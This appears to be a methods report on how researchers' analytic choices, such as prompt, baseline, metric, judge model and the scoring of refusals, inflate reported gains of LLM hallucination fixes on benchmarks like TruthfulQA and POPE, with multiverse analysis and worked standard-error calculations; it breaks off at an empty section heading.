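# How much analytic flexibility inflates reported gains in LLM hallucination mitigation

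## What a hallucination fix is and how its gain is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text, which is usually fluent but sometimes wrong. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities.

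A hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported by the source or image it should be based on. Examples include an invented date in a biography and a bench in the description of a photograph that shows no bench. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had people check 5,000 ChatGPT replies and found hallucinated content in 977 (19.5%). The team had kept the queries on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, expecting errors there, so the rate depends on that choice.

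An inference-time fix is meant to lower the hallucination rate by changing how a trained model is prompted or decoded. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that such fixes are popular because they work on existing models and need no training run. Further training on human preferences and retrieving outside documents are other remedies, which this report does not cover.

Papers on these fixes report a gain, which is the score with the fix minus the score of a baseline, in percentage points. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) puts the published gains on TruthfulQA, the most common test for text models, at 10 to 30 points. Some of that gain may come from how researchers ran and scored the test rather than from the fix. Several teams have re-tested fixes while varying some of these choices, but no published study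 appears to have varied all of them.

### The main families of fix

Contrastive decoding compares two sets of next-token probabilities, one from the model of interest and one from a weaker or deliberately degraded run. In the original version, *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), a token's score is its log-probability under a large "expert" model minus its log-probability under a small "amateur" model. A plausibility constraint first removes tokens that are far less probable than the top token, since an absurd token could otherwise get the highest score.

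Layer contrast takes both sets of probabilities from one model. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) subtracts an early layer's prediction from the final layer's. In the paper's example, the wrong answer "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the right answer "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones, so the subtraction favors Olympia.

Activation steering changes the model's internal state. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to find the attention heads (small components inside each layer) whose activity best separates true answers from false ones. While the model writes, ITI shifts those heads' activity in the "truthful" direction, with a strength the user sets.

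Learned adapters are a borderline case because researchers train a small add-on that adjusts the token scores or the internal state, but leave the model itself frozen. One adapter that Sun tests has 2.3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model it adjusts.

Prompting methods change the model's instructions but keep the same decoding rule. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason before it answers. In self-critique, the model reviews and revises its first answer in a second pass.

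### What the benchmarks ask

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) consists of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Graders give each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score. An answer that you will have seven years of bad luck scores 0. An answer that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces scores 0.9, as mostly true. "I have no comment" scores 1.0, because it asserts nothing false.

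A model that refused every question would therefore be perfectly truthful. To guard against this, graders also score informativeness, and a refusal gets only 0.1 on that measure. An answer passes on either measure if it scores 0.5 or more, and papers usually report the percentages of answers that are truthful, that are informative, and that are both. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human participant scored 94% and 87%.

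Human grading is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Their GPT-judge matched the human verdict on 90 to 96% of answers in validation. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, which is scored only on the probabilities the model gives to prewritten true and false answers. MC1 measures whether a true answer gets the highest probability, while MC2 and MC3 average over all the answers.

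HaluEval contains 35,000 samples. One item asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the planted wrong answer is "Labour Party". The model sees one of the two and must decide whether it is hallucinated. The score is accuracy, so guessing gets about 50%. ChatGPT reached 62.59% on the question-answering part. This tests how well a model recognizes hallucinations, which is a different skill from avoiding them in its own answers.

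POPE is a yes/no test for models that read images. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) ask questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. They choose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The full benchmark has 27,000 questions, with six per image under each method for 500 images from each of three collections (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025). Papers report accuracy or F1, which combines precision and recall, and the two can differ widely. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the frequent-object set and scored 50% on accuracy and 66.67 on F1.

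CHAIR counts invented objects in image captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a picture without a bench captioned "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three objects mentioned, the bench, is invented, so the per-object score is 0.33. The per-sentence score is 1.00 because the sentence contains at least one invented object. Lower scores are better. CHAIR uses a list of synonyms to recognize 80 kinds of object, and it doesn't count invented objects of any other kind.

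CHAIR does not specify the captioning prompt or the number of images. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows up to 512 tokens. *Look Carefully* (2026) uses 500 randomly chosen images.

### One answer, from prompt to gain

Chuang and colleagues print a few individual answers with their scores. In one example, LLaMA-33B, a 2023 Meta model not trained to follow instructions, answers the TruthfulQA question "What are the effects of red shoes?"

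The team asks the question with the benchmark's default prompt, which contains six sample questions with answers. The answer to one, about the square root of banana, is "I have no comment," which gives the model an example of how to refuse. The team then decodes greedily, once without the fix and once with it. DoLa has additional settings, including a cut-off for the plausibility constraint, a repetition penalty, and a range of early layers to contrast.

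Without DoLa, the model answers "I have no comment," and with DoLa, it answers that red shoes make it harder to hide. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3, scores the refusal 1.0 for truth and 0.0 for information, and the second answer 0.0 for truth and 1.0 for information. On this question, the fix lowers truthfulness by a full point and raises informativeness by a full point, but the combined score stays at zero.

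The gain is then the average score on the benchmark with the fix minus the average without it. LLaMA-33B was truthful on 62.5% of questions without DoLa and 56.4% with it, a drop of 6.1 points. Its combined truthful-and-informative score rose from 31.7 to 49.1, a gain of 17.4. The two results differ mostly because the model declined to comment on 38.1% of questions without DoLa and 8.2% with it.

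A researcher could also leave the refusals out. If every refusal counted as truthful, the reported percentages imply that the model was right on about 39% of the questions it did answer, and on about 53% with DoLa. The truthfulness gain is then +13 instead of −6, with not one answer changed. (The two runs answered different sets of questions, so this comparison has a weakness too.)

There were alternatives at every step. The table lists the choices, with options that appear in published work.

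| Choice | What the researcher settles | Some options in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model receives the fix | Base LLaMA models (Chuang and colleagues); models trained to follow instructions (Sun) |
| Prompt | The text around the question | TruthfulQA's default; a "helpful" version that urges care; no prompt at all |
| Decoding | How the model picks tokens, and how many | Greedy; sampling at a low temperature, which favors probable tokens; top-p sampling, which drops the improbable ones |
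| Baseline | What the fix has to beat | The same model decoded greedily; a tuned temperature; worked examples in the prompt; a rival fix |
| Metric | What counts as success | Truthful; truthful and informative; MC1, MC2 or MC3; accuracy or F1; CHAIR per object or per sentence |
| Threshold | Where a graded score becomes a pass | A cut at 0.5; no cut, averaging the raw scores |
| Judge | Who or what grades the answers | People; GPT-judge; a general model such as Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen-235B |
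| Judge prompt | The instructions to the judge | A short default; a detailed rubric |
| Subset | Which part of the benchmark | All 817 questions; the 437 left after removing those GPT-3 reliably got right; one of POPE's three ways of picking absent objects |
| Sample size | How many items | 100, 200 or 817 questions (Sun); 500 images |
| Seed | Which random draw, and how many runs | One run; an average over three or five |
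| Treatment of refusals | How "I have no comment" counts | As truthful; as uninformative; left out |

With only two options in each row, there are 4,096 combinations. Some make no sense (POPE needs no judge model), but some rows have far more than two options. Few conventions limit these choices. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) observe in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that there are no design standards for LLM judges and that researchers typically choose the model, prompt and rating scale by intuition.

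Some choices can produce a gain even if the fix has no effect. *HalluLens* (2025) cites a result from HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark, in which the hallucination rate rose from 26% to 34% when top-p sampling replaced greedy decoding. A researcher who used top-p sampling for the baseline and greedy decoding for the fix could attribute that eight-point difference to the fix.

The measured gain depends just as much on the baseline. In one comparison on LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the truthful-and-informative score from 30.5 to 43.5, a gain of 13 points. Li and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, which puts benchmark questions with good answers into the prompt, and it scored 49.5 without ITI. Adding ITI raised that to 51.4, a gain of only 1.9 points. It is debatable which baseline is right. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA to be used without such examples and suspected that such examples would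 overstate a model's truthfulness outside the benchmark. But ITI also learns from TruthfulQA questions, and in this comparison both methods used the same 5% of them.

### Gain, inflation and survival

A specification is one complete set of choices, one option from each row of the table. Call it *s*. The gain is then a function of the specification:

*g*(*s*) = score with the fix under *s* − score of the baseline under *s*

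For CHAIR and other error rates, where lower is better, the sign flips. A paper's headline is the value of *g* at one specification. Inflation is the distance between that value and the middle of the range:

inflation = reported gain − median of *g*(*s*) over all defensible specifications

Chuang and colleagues report five TruthfulQA scores that bear on truthfulness. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa changes these scores by −6.1 (truthful), −1.2 (MC1), +9.8 (MC3), +12.8 (MC2) and +17.4 points (truthful and informative). They advertise the last score in their abstract, so the inflation, which is the advertised gain minus the median gain of 9.8, is 7.6 points. On LLaMA-7B, the five gains range from 6.6 to 23.2 with a median of 12.9, and the advertised gain is 13.9, so the inflation is 1 point.

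These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because they vary just one of the table's twelve rows and the five scores are percentages of different things. They also depend heavily on what counts as "defensible". Someone who rejected MC3 would get a median of 5.8 for LLaMA-33B and an inflation of 11.6.

Flexibility systematically inflates reported gains only when larger gains are more likely to become the headline result. Trying several specifications and reporting the best has this effect. So does tuning the fix carefully while leaving the baseline at its default settings, which can happen without any intent to mislead. If a researcher had instead picked one of the five metrics for LLaMA-33B at random before seeing any results, the expected gain would have been the average of the five, 6.5 points, and the expected inflation relative to the median would have been about −3 points. A wide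 spread of gains shows how much inflation was possible, but not whether it occurred. Chuang and colleagues did report the two unfavorable scores alongside the three favorable ones.

A re-test can also show whether a gain survives, meaning that it persists under other defensible choices. Survival has three levels. At the lowest, the gain keeps the same sign. At the next, it is statistically distinguishable from zero, so chance in the draw of questions or the random seed is an unlikely explanation. At the third, it is larger than the gain from a trivial control, such as a small change of temperature. Li and colleagues ran such a control on ITI by pushing the model's activations in a random direction, which raised the truthful-and-informative score by 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 for the best truthful direction in the same experiment.

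A gain can pass one level and fail another. With enough questions, a gain of half a point is distinguishable from zero, but it may be no larger than the gain from changing the sampling temperature. A five-point gain in a small sample may exceed the gain from every control and still be compatible with chance.

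## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Methods for tracing one result across many specifications come from psychology and economics. Researchers in those fields also choose among defensible options, such as which variables to use, which observations to drop and which statistical model to fit. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how much these "researcher degrees of freedom" matter. By convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. This threshold limits false positives to 5% only if the researcher runs one test and reports it whatever the outcome.

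The team generated random samples, ran several analyses on each, and counted how often at least one was significant. PSU Psychology's *Questionable research practices* lists the four kinds of flexibility in these simulations: choosing among outcome measures, choosing the sample size, using control variables, and reporting only some of the experimental conditions. Together, these raised the false-positive rate to about 60%, according to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a commentary on the paper.

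Analytic flexibility can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one analysis, because they might have run a different one if the data had looked different. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this the "garden of forking paths". Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman stress in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that the phrase describes an ordinary workflow, including their own, and is not an accusation of misconduct.

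*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running all the reasonable analyses and reporting all the results. Researchers can process the same raw data into many different data sets, and each can give a different answer. The paper's example was a study of women's fertility and political attitudes, for which it presented 120 to 210 specifications. Later multiverses have had thousands or even billions.

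Specification-curve analysis appeared at about the same time. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added an ordered plot of the results and a significance test for the whole set. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, recommends "multiverse analysis" as the general term and treats the specification curve as one way to plot and test a multiverse.

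### The procedure, step by step

Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrate their method on a 2014 paper that reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. The analyst first lists every decision between the hypothesis and the final number, with the reasonable options for each. The hurricane analysis involved five decisions: which storms to exclude as outliers, how to score the femininity of a name, which other variables to control for, which regression model to fit, and what form the predicted effect should take.

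The analyst then combines the options in every possible way and keeps the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate another. For example, the logarithms of *x* + 1 and *x* + 1.1 are two versions of one choice, so only one should stay. Short and colleagues add that the analyst has to judge whole combinations, because options that are sound separately can be incompatible. The hurricane example had 1,728 specifications.

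The next step is to run the specifications. If there are too many to run in full, a random sample of a few thousand is enough. In the hurricane example, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

The specification curve plots these estimates from smallest to largest. A grid below the curve marks the options that produced each estimate, so a reader can see which options cluster at either end. A negative hurricane estimate, for example, required an unusual combination of options, including one particular regression model and no control for the year.

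The analyst can also put a number on each choice's influence. A common measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in results that one choice accounts for:

η² = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*ḡ*ⱼ − *ḡ*)² / Σₛ(*g*(*s*) − *ḡ*)²

Here *ḡ* is the mean gain over all specifications, *ḡ*ⱼ is the mean over those that use option *j*, and *n*ⱼ is the number of those specifications. A value of 0 means the options have the same average gain, and a value of 1 means this choice accounts for all the variation. If the grid contains every combination equally often, the shares for the separate choices add up to at most 1, and the remainder comes from interactions between them.

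A single analytic choice can produce most of the variation in results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents independently estimate trends in the trading of one investment fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variance in the agents' answers about volume.

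### Testing the whole curve

All 1,728 specifications use the same storms, so a chance pattern in the data pushes most of the estimates in the same direction. The 1,704 estimates are therefore weaker evidence than 1,704 independent results would be, and standard formulas for combining independent tests don't apply.

Simonsohn and colleagues solve this by resampling. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between name and deaths but leaves the other data unchanged. They then compute all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeat this 500 times. This produces a set of curves for the case where names have no effect. They compare the real curve with these on three statistics: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the majority sign, and the share that have that sign and are statistically significant.

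The curve from the real hurricane data looked similar to those from the shuffled data. Of the 500 shuffled data sets, 425 produced at least 37 significant estimates, the number found in the real data, which gives a *p*-value of 0.85. The *p*-values were 0.46 for the median estimate and 0.16 for the share of estimates with the same sign.

The team also re-analyzed a field experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés. All 90 specifications found that résumés with distinctively Black names drew fewer calls, with a median difference of 3.1 percentage points. The median and the number of significant results were both far outside what shuffled data produced (*p* < 0.002). But the agreement in sign alone had a *p*-value of 0.125, so it can be weak evidence even when every specification agrees. The same caution applies to the lowest level of survival, which requires only that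 a gain keep its sign.

Shuffling requires a condition that the experimenter could have assigned differently. For other data, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed cases with replacement. Short and colleagues describe several newer tests that allow for dependence between specifications, but consider this part of the method unsettled.

### Which specifications belong

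The main objection to multiverse analysis is that a large grid of analyses can hide a real effect. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) points out how quickly combinations that include a poor option multiply. If there are five decisions, each with one better and one worse option, only 1 of the 32 combinations (about 3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per decision, one of them best, the share falls to 0.4%, and the median result mostly reflects inferior analyses.

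They built a data set to show this. It had 300 simulated patients and a true effect of inflammation on depression of 0.20, in standardized units. A mechanical multiverse crossed 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median over these 1,216 specifications was 0.01, and only 27% were significant. The authors then kept only the options they could justify as equivalent. This left six specifications, all significant, with a median of 0.15. (Imperfect measurement accounts for some of the remaining shortfall.)

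The example shows that dilution can happen, but not how often it happens in published work. It also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on which specifications are pruned. The six good specifications assumed, correctly, that fatigue was a consequence of depression. Another six assumed that fatigue was a step on the way from inflammation to depression, and their median was −0.02. The two sets led to opposite conclusions, and an analyst without the simulation's code could not have determined from the data which assumption was correct.

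Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore ask the analyst to classify each decision before combining any options. If there is good reason to think the options measure the same effect about equally well, they can go in the same multiverse. If one option is known to be worse, the analyst should drop it. If it is unclear whether the options are equivalent, the analyst should run them as separate, openly exploratory multiverses.

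Rohrer and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that it will settle many disputes. They expect the uncertain cases to be common, and they warn that researchers could judge options equivalent based on whether those options support the result they want. They cite a dispute over digital technology and teenagers' well-being, in which two teams ran specification curves on the same three data sets. One team concluded that any association was small, while the other, which looked at girls and social media, found a substantial negative one.

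Short and colleagues distinguish two standards for specifications. A specification is *defensible* if it could pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper. Two specifications are *equivalent* if they are interchangeable on a stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing. Defensibility is enough for studying how results vary across a field's practices, but estimating one particular effect may also require equivalence.

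This distinction applies well to hallucination mitigation. To learn how far researchers could have moved a headline gain, one should include every metric and baseline that reviewers would accept, since authors do choose among them. Estimating the size of the gain requires first defining "the gain", so that a correct analysis is not lost among analyses that answer other questions.

Simonsohn and colleagues expected the method to show which arguments about valid analyses matter, not to end those arguments. After the hurricane paper appeared, the journal printed four critiques, each proposing a different specification. By the team's count, nearly 1,700 specifications could have supported such a critique, and 37 could have supported a defense of the original finding.

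### Noise and changes of quantity

Some choices, such as the random seed or which questions are randomly drawn from a benchmark, change the measured gain only by chance. Averaging the results over these choices is sensible because they all estimate the same number.

Other choices, including the metric, the treatment of refusals and the baseline, change which quantity is being estimated. For example, DoLa lowered the percentage of truthful answers on LLaMA-33B but raised the percentage that were both truthful and informative. These results do not contradict each other because the two percentages measure different things, and the average of the two changes has no clear meaning.

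Judge models fall in between. Two judges may measure the same thing with different accuracy, and even unbiased errors shrink the measured gain. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a fraction *e* of answers, at random. If the true pass rate is *p*, the measured rate is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*), so the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% errors, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8. A multiverse that included several poor judges would dilute the gain as Del Giudice and Gangestad describe. If a judge's errors favor one system's style of answer, they can raise or lower the measured gain.

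Prompts are harder to classify. If the authors claim that a fix works in general, rewording the instructions is a fair test of that claim. But if the new wording urges the model to refuse when in doubt, it may already have the effect the fix is meant to have, and the test then measures only what the fix adds to that instruction.

Separating these cases can remove much of the apparent disagreement. In one project, 29 teams analyzed whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin; 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. Rohrer and colleagues cite a later re-analysis in which the results varied much less when only analyses that plausibly addressed the same question were included.

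The median also needs care, because how often a result appears across specifications depends on how many similar options the analyst listed. A more frequent result is therefore not more likely to be correct. Rohrer and colleagues call the mistake of treating frequency as evidence of correctness an "illusion of probability", a term they take from work on visualizing multiverses. Inflation depends on the median and has the same weakness, so it should be reported with the full range.

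### Multiverses with language models

The closest published work to a multiverse analysis of hallucination fixes comes from survey research, where some social scientists use language models as synthetic respondents. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh examine how much the answers depend on the prompt. Their method, Prompt Specification Curve Analysis, varies the model, persona, question framing, system instruction style, temperature and number of worked examples. They applied it to a 2,592-cell multiverse across six models, with 600 specifications, using three questions from a 2024 American election survey.

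The difference between simulated partisans kept its expected direction in 95% of cases on two questions and 83% on the third. The framing of the question was the most influential choice on gun control, with an η² of 0.160 against 0.065 for the choice of model, but the model mattered most on the other two questions. The size of the difference was less trustworthy than its direction. On well-posed questions, the simulated partisan gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real respondents.

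Crainic and colleagues measured simulated opinions rather than errors, and they did not compare a mitigation method with a baseline. Their result is still relevant to designing a re-test. If the most important choice changes from one survey question to the next, a team can't assume that the choice that mattered most on TruthfulQA will also matter most on POPE.

Language models can also run multiverse analyses. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one AI agent lists the possible choices in a published paper, a second rates their validity, a third computes the results and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, covering 1,755 specifications in total. Across papers, the share of specifications whose estimate had the same sign as the published one ranged from 22% to 100%, and the share that were also significant ranged from 0% to 78%. Model use cost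 $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56.

A paper's survival rate was not always a reliable guide to whether its conclusion was sound. In one paper, the effect was positive in all 216 specifications, but the typical estimate was about half the published size. In another, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the treatment had happened. Five of the ten papers included an explicit assurance of robustness that did not hold up in the paper's own data.

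The agents did not settle which specifications belong. When a second company's model repeated the process, it agreed with the first on the validity of 221 of 334 matched options (66%) and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, the survival rate was 10% with the first model and 46% with the second, because the second never proposed a control that the first had required. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models.

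Automated analysis also makes it easier to search for a preferred answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 AI analyses of three data sets using five personas, ranging from an analyst who thought the hypothesis implausible to one told to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Excluding the third of runs that an AI auditor rejected narrowed the gap but did not close it. A team that uses AI agents to re-test a hallucination fix should therefore publish the instructions it gave them.

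### Survival rates in social science

The largest comparison so far used human analysts. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many co-authors (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim. Each analyst chose a method and reported one main result, for a total of 504 re-analyses.

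| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Re-analyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Re-analyses with no effect or an inconclusive result | 24% |
| Re-analyses with the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every re-analyst upheld | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the re-analysts upheld | 80% |
| Effect sizes within 0.05 of the original (Cohen's *d*) | 34% |
| Effect sizes within 0.20 of the original | 57% |

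The median effect, measured as Cohen's *d* (a difference in standard deviations), fell from 0.43 in the original studies to 0.35 in the re-analyses, and the mean fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have leaned toward large effects, the re-analysts toward small ones, or both. Re-analysts had also seen the published studies, which could have led some to follow the original method and others to depart from it.

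These figures are a point of comparison, not an estimate for hallucination fixes. Researchers can ask a model the same benchmark questions with and without the fix, which avoids many of the problems of observational data. In the social-science project, conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational studies. But the re-analysts worked with fixed data, while someone re-testing a fix can also change the prompt and the baseline, which produces new data and gives the result more ways to change.

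### A 216-specification design for one fix

No one appears to have published a full specification curve for a hallucination fix, but a modest one would be practical. Suppose a team wants to re-test a decoding fix on TruthfulQA and chooses the following options before running anything.

| Choice | Options | What the options require |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (3) | TruthfulQA's default; the "helpful" version; no prompt | New answers from the model |
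| Baseline (2) | Greedy decoding; a tuned temperature | New answers from the model |
| Judge (3) | GPT-judge; Llama-3.3-70B; Qwen-235B | New verdicts on stored answers |
| Metric (3) | Truthful; truthful and informative; truthful with refusals left out | Arithmetic on stored verdicts |
| Subset (4) | All 817 questions; the 437 that remained after filtering against GPT-3; the other 380; a random 200 | Arithmetic on stored verdicts |

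The choices combine into 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 216 specifications, but these require only nine runs of the benchmark, because the model runs in three versions (with the fix and with each baseline) under three prompts. The nine runs produce 7,353 answers. The three judges then each grade every stored answer for truth and informativeness, which makes 22,059 gradings. The results for all 216 specifications can be calculated from these grades.

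The number of specifications depends on the metrics. If the team replaced the third metric with MC1, which needs no judge, the MC1 results would be identical under all three judges, and removing the duplicates would leave 168 specifications. MC1 would also require new computation, because the stored answers don't include the model's probabilities for the prewritten answers.

To show how much flexibility the original authors had, the team should plot all 216 gains together. Comparing the published gain with their median then gives the inflation, provided that both come from the same model and benchmark. To estimate the effect itself, the team should split the plot by metric and baseline into six curves of 36 specifications, since each pairing measures a different effect. It could also drop the specifications that use the random 200-question subset from these curves, because they estimate the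 same effect as those that use all 817 questions, but less precisely.

The specifications overlap heavily because each pairing of a prompt with a baseline supplies 36 of the gains from only two runs. One lucky run can therefore shift dozens of gains together. To allow for this, the team can bootstrap the questions by drawing 817 with replacement, keeping all nine answers to each question together with their verdicts, and recomputing the 216 gains. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a confidence interval for the median gain without any more model calls.

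The team can adapt the hurricane shuffle to test a curve against the null hypothesis of no effect. For each question, the team tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the answers produced with the fix and those from the baseline, and applies the same toss under every prompt, judge and metric. It then compares the real median with the medians from the shuffled data. It should do this separately for each baseline, because the two baselines may differ even if the fix does nothing.

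A fourth judge would add 72 specifications without requiring new answers. A fourth prompt would also add 72, but the model would have to produce 2,451 more answers for the judges to grade. A second model would double the total work. When computing is expensive, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that computational social scientists run a "mini-multiverse" of the most important combinations. It advises researchers to register the selection in advance, because choosing which combinations are important is itself a researcher degree of freedom.

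## How much inflation chance and selection can produce

Suppose a mitigation method changes some of a model's answers but, over many questions, spoils as many as it corrects. On any one benchmark it will still show a small gain or loss by chance. A researcher who tries it under several specifications and reports the best result will usually report a gain. The expected size of that gain depends on the standard error of a single result, the number of specifications, and how strongly their errors are correlated.

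### The standard error of a paired gain

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured gain and the gain on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from such a supply. When two systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each question, because both systems tend to do worse on the same questions.

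For pass/fail scores, the difference is +1 if only the fix passes (a win), −1 if only the baseline passes (a loss), and 0 if they tie. With *W* wins and *L* losses on *N* questions, the gain is the average difference:

*g* = (*W* − *L*)/*N*

The square of the difference is 1 for each win or loss and 0 for each tie, so the average square is (*W* + *L*)/*N*. The variance is this average minus the square of the gain, and the standard error follows:

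SE = √{[(*W* + *L*)/*N* − *g*²]/*N*}

In Sun's re-test on TruthfulQA, one learned adapter had 72 wins and 88 losses on 817 questions, a gain of −16/817, or −2.0 points. Verdicts changed on 160 questions, a share of 0.1958, and subtracting the squared gain (0.0004) leaves a variance of 0.1955. Dividing by 817 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0155, or 1.55 points. If the two systems had answered separate sets of 817 questions, each scoring about 60%, the standard error would have been 2.4 points.

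If verdicts change at the same rate on a test of only 100 questions, 19 or 20 of them change and the standard error is 4.4 points. If 16 change, it is 4.0 points. The examples below use 4 points for a 100-question test, which is slightly low.

Many papers do not report wins and losses, but the standard error can still be estimated from accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's accuracy. At 60% accuracy on 817 questions, this rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.7 points, not far from 1.55. It may overstate the noise for a hallucination fix, since the same model's results with and without the fix probably agree more often than the results of two different models.

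These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but POPE's are not, because it asks 18 questions about each image. Miller's correction treats each group of related questions as a unit. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it tripled the standard error of a model's score. Treating 27,000 POPE questions as independent could therefore make a gain look much more certain than it is.

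### The best of *k* useless results

Now let a researcher try the useless fix under *k* specifications, and suppose at first that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error. The probability that one result falls below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*), so the probability that all *k* do is Φ(*x*)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest result. Its average, in standard errors, is

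*m*(*k*) = *k* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of *x*. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, which also covers the second largest value, the third, and so on.

For one specification the answer is 0, because a useless fix has no gain on average. It rises to 0.56 for two specifications, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. All 216 specifications in the TruthfulQA design described earlier would bring it to only about 2.8, even if they were independent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that a common shortcut, √(2 ln *k*), is accurate only for very large *k*. For twenty specifications it gives 2.45, which is 31% too high.

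Multiplying *m*(*k*) by the standard error gives the expected gain in points. The best of twenty independent null results averages 1.87 × 4 = 7.5 points on 100 questions and 1.87 × 1.55 = 2.9 points on 817 questions. These gains are also the expected inflation, since the median of the twenty results averages zero.

Reporting a significance test for the best result does not help much. In a two-sided 5% test, a specification with no real effect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. With twenty such specifications, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

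### When specifications share their errors

Real specifications reuse the same questions, just as the hurricane analyses reused the same storms. Choosing the highest result adds no inflation from the luck they share, because that luck shifts all the results together.

Suppose every pair of specifications has the same correlation *r* between its errors, with *r* at least zero. One can then write each error as a shared part plus a separate part:

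error of specification *j* = SE × (√*r* · *C* + √(1 − *r*) · *Z*ⱼ)

Here *C* and all the *Z*ⱼ are independent standard normal variables. *C* is the same for every specification, so it has no influence on which one wins, and its average is zero. Only the *Z*ⱼ compete. The expected best result is therefore

SE × √(1 − *r*) × *m*(*k*)

With *r* = 0.8, the factor √(1 − *r*) is 0.45, so a little more than half of the inflation disappears.

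| Specifications tried | *m*(*k*) | 100 questions, independent | 100 questions, *r* = 0.8 | 817 questions, independent | 817 questions, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The last four columns show the average gain, in points, reported for a useless fix. The chance that at least one of twenty specifications shows a significant gain also falls, from 40% to about 11%.

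The value of *r* depends on what differs between specifications. If one uses all 817 TruthfulQA questions and another uses 437 of them, and the 437 are typical of the rest, the correlation is √(437/817) = 0.73. Specifications with different prompts share less of their error because each prompt produces new answers. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and scored each rewrite against the current version. In their data, error not shared by the two versions made up 44 to 60% of the error variance, which implies a correlation of 0.40 to 0.56. At those values, inflation is 66 to 77% of what it would be if the specifications were independent.

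### Selection effects that researchers have measured

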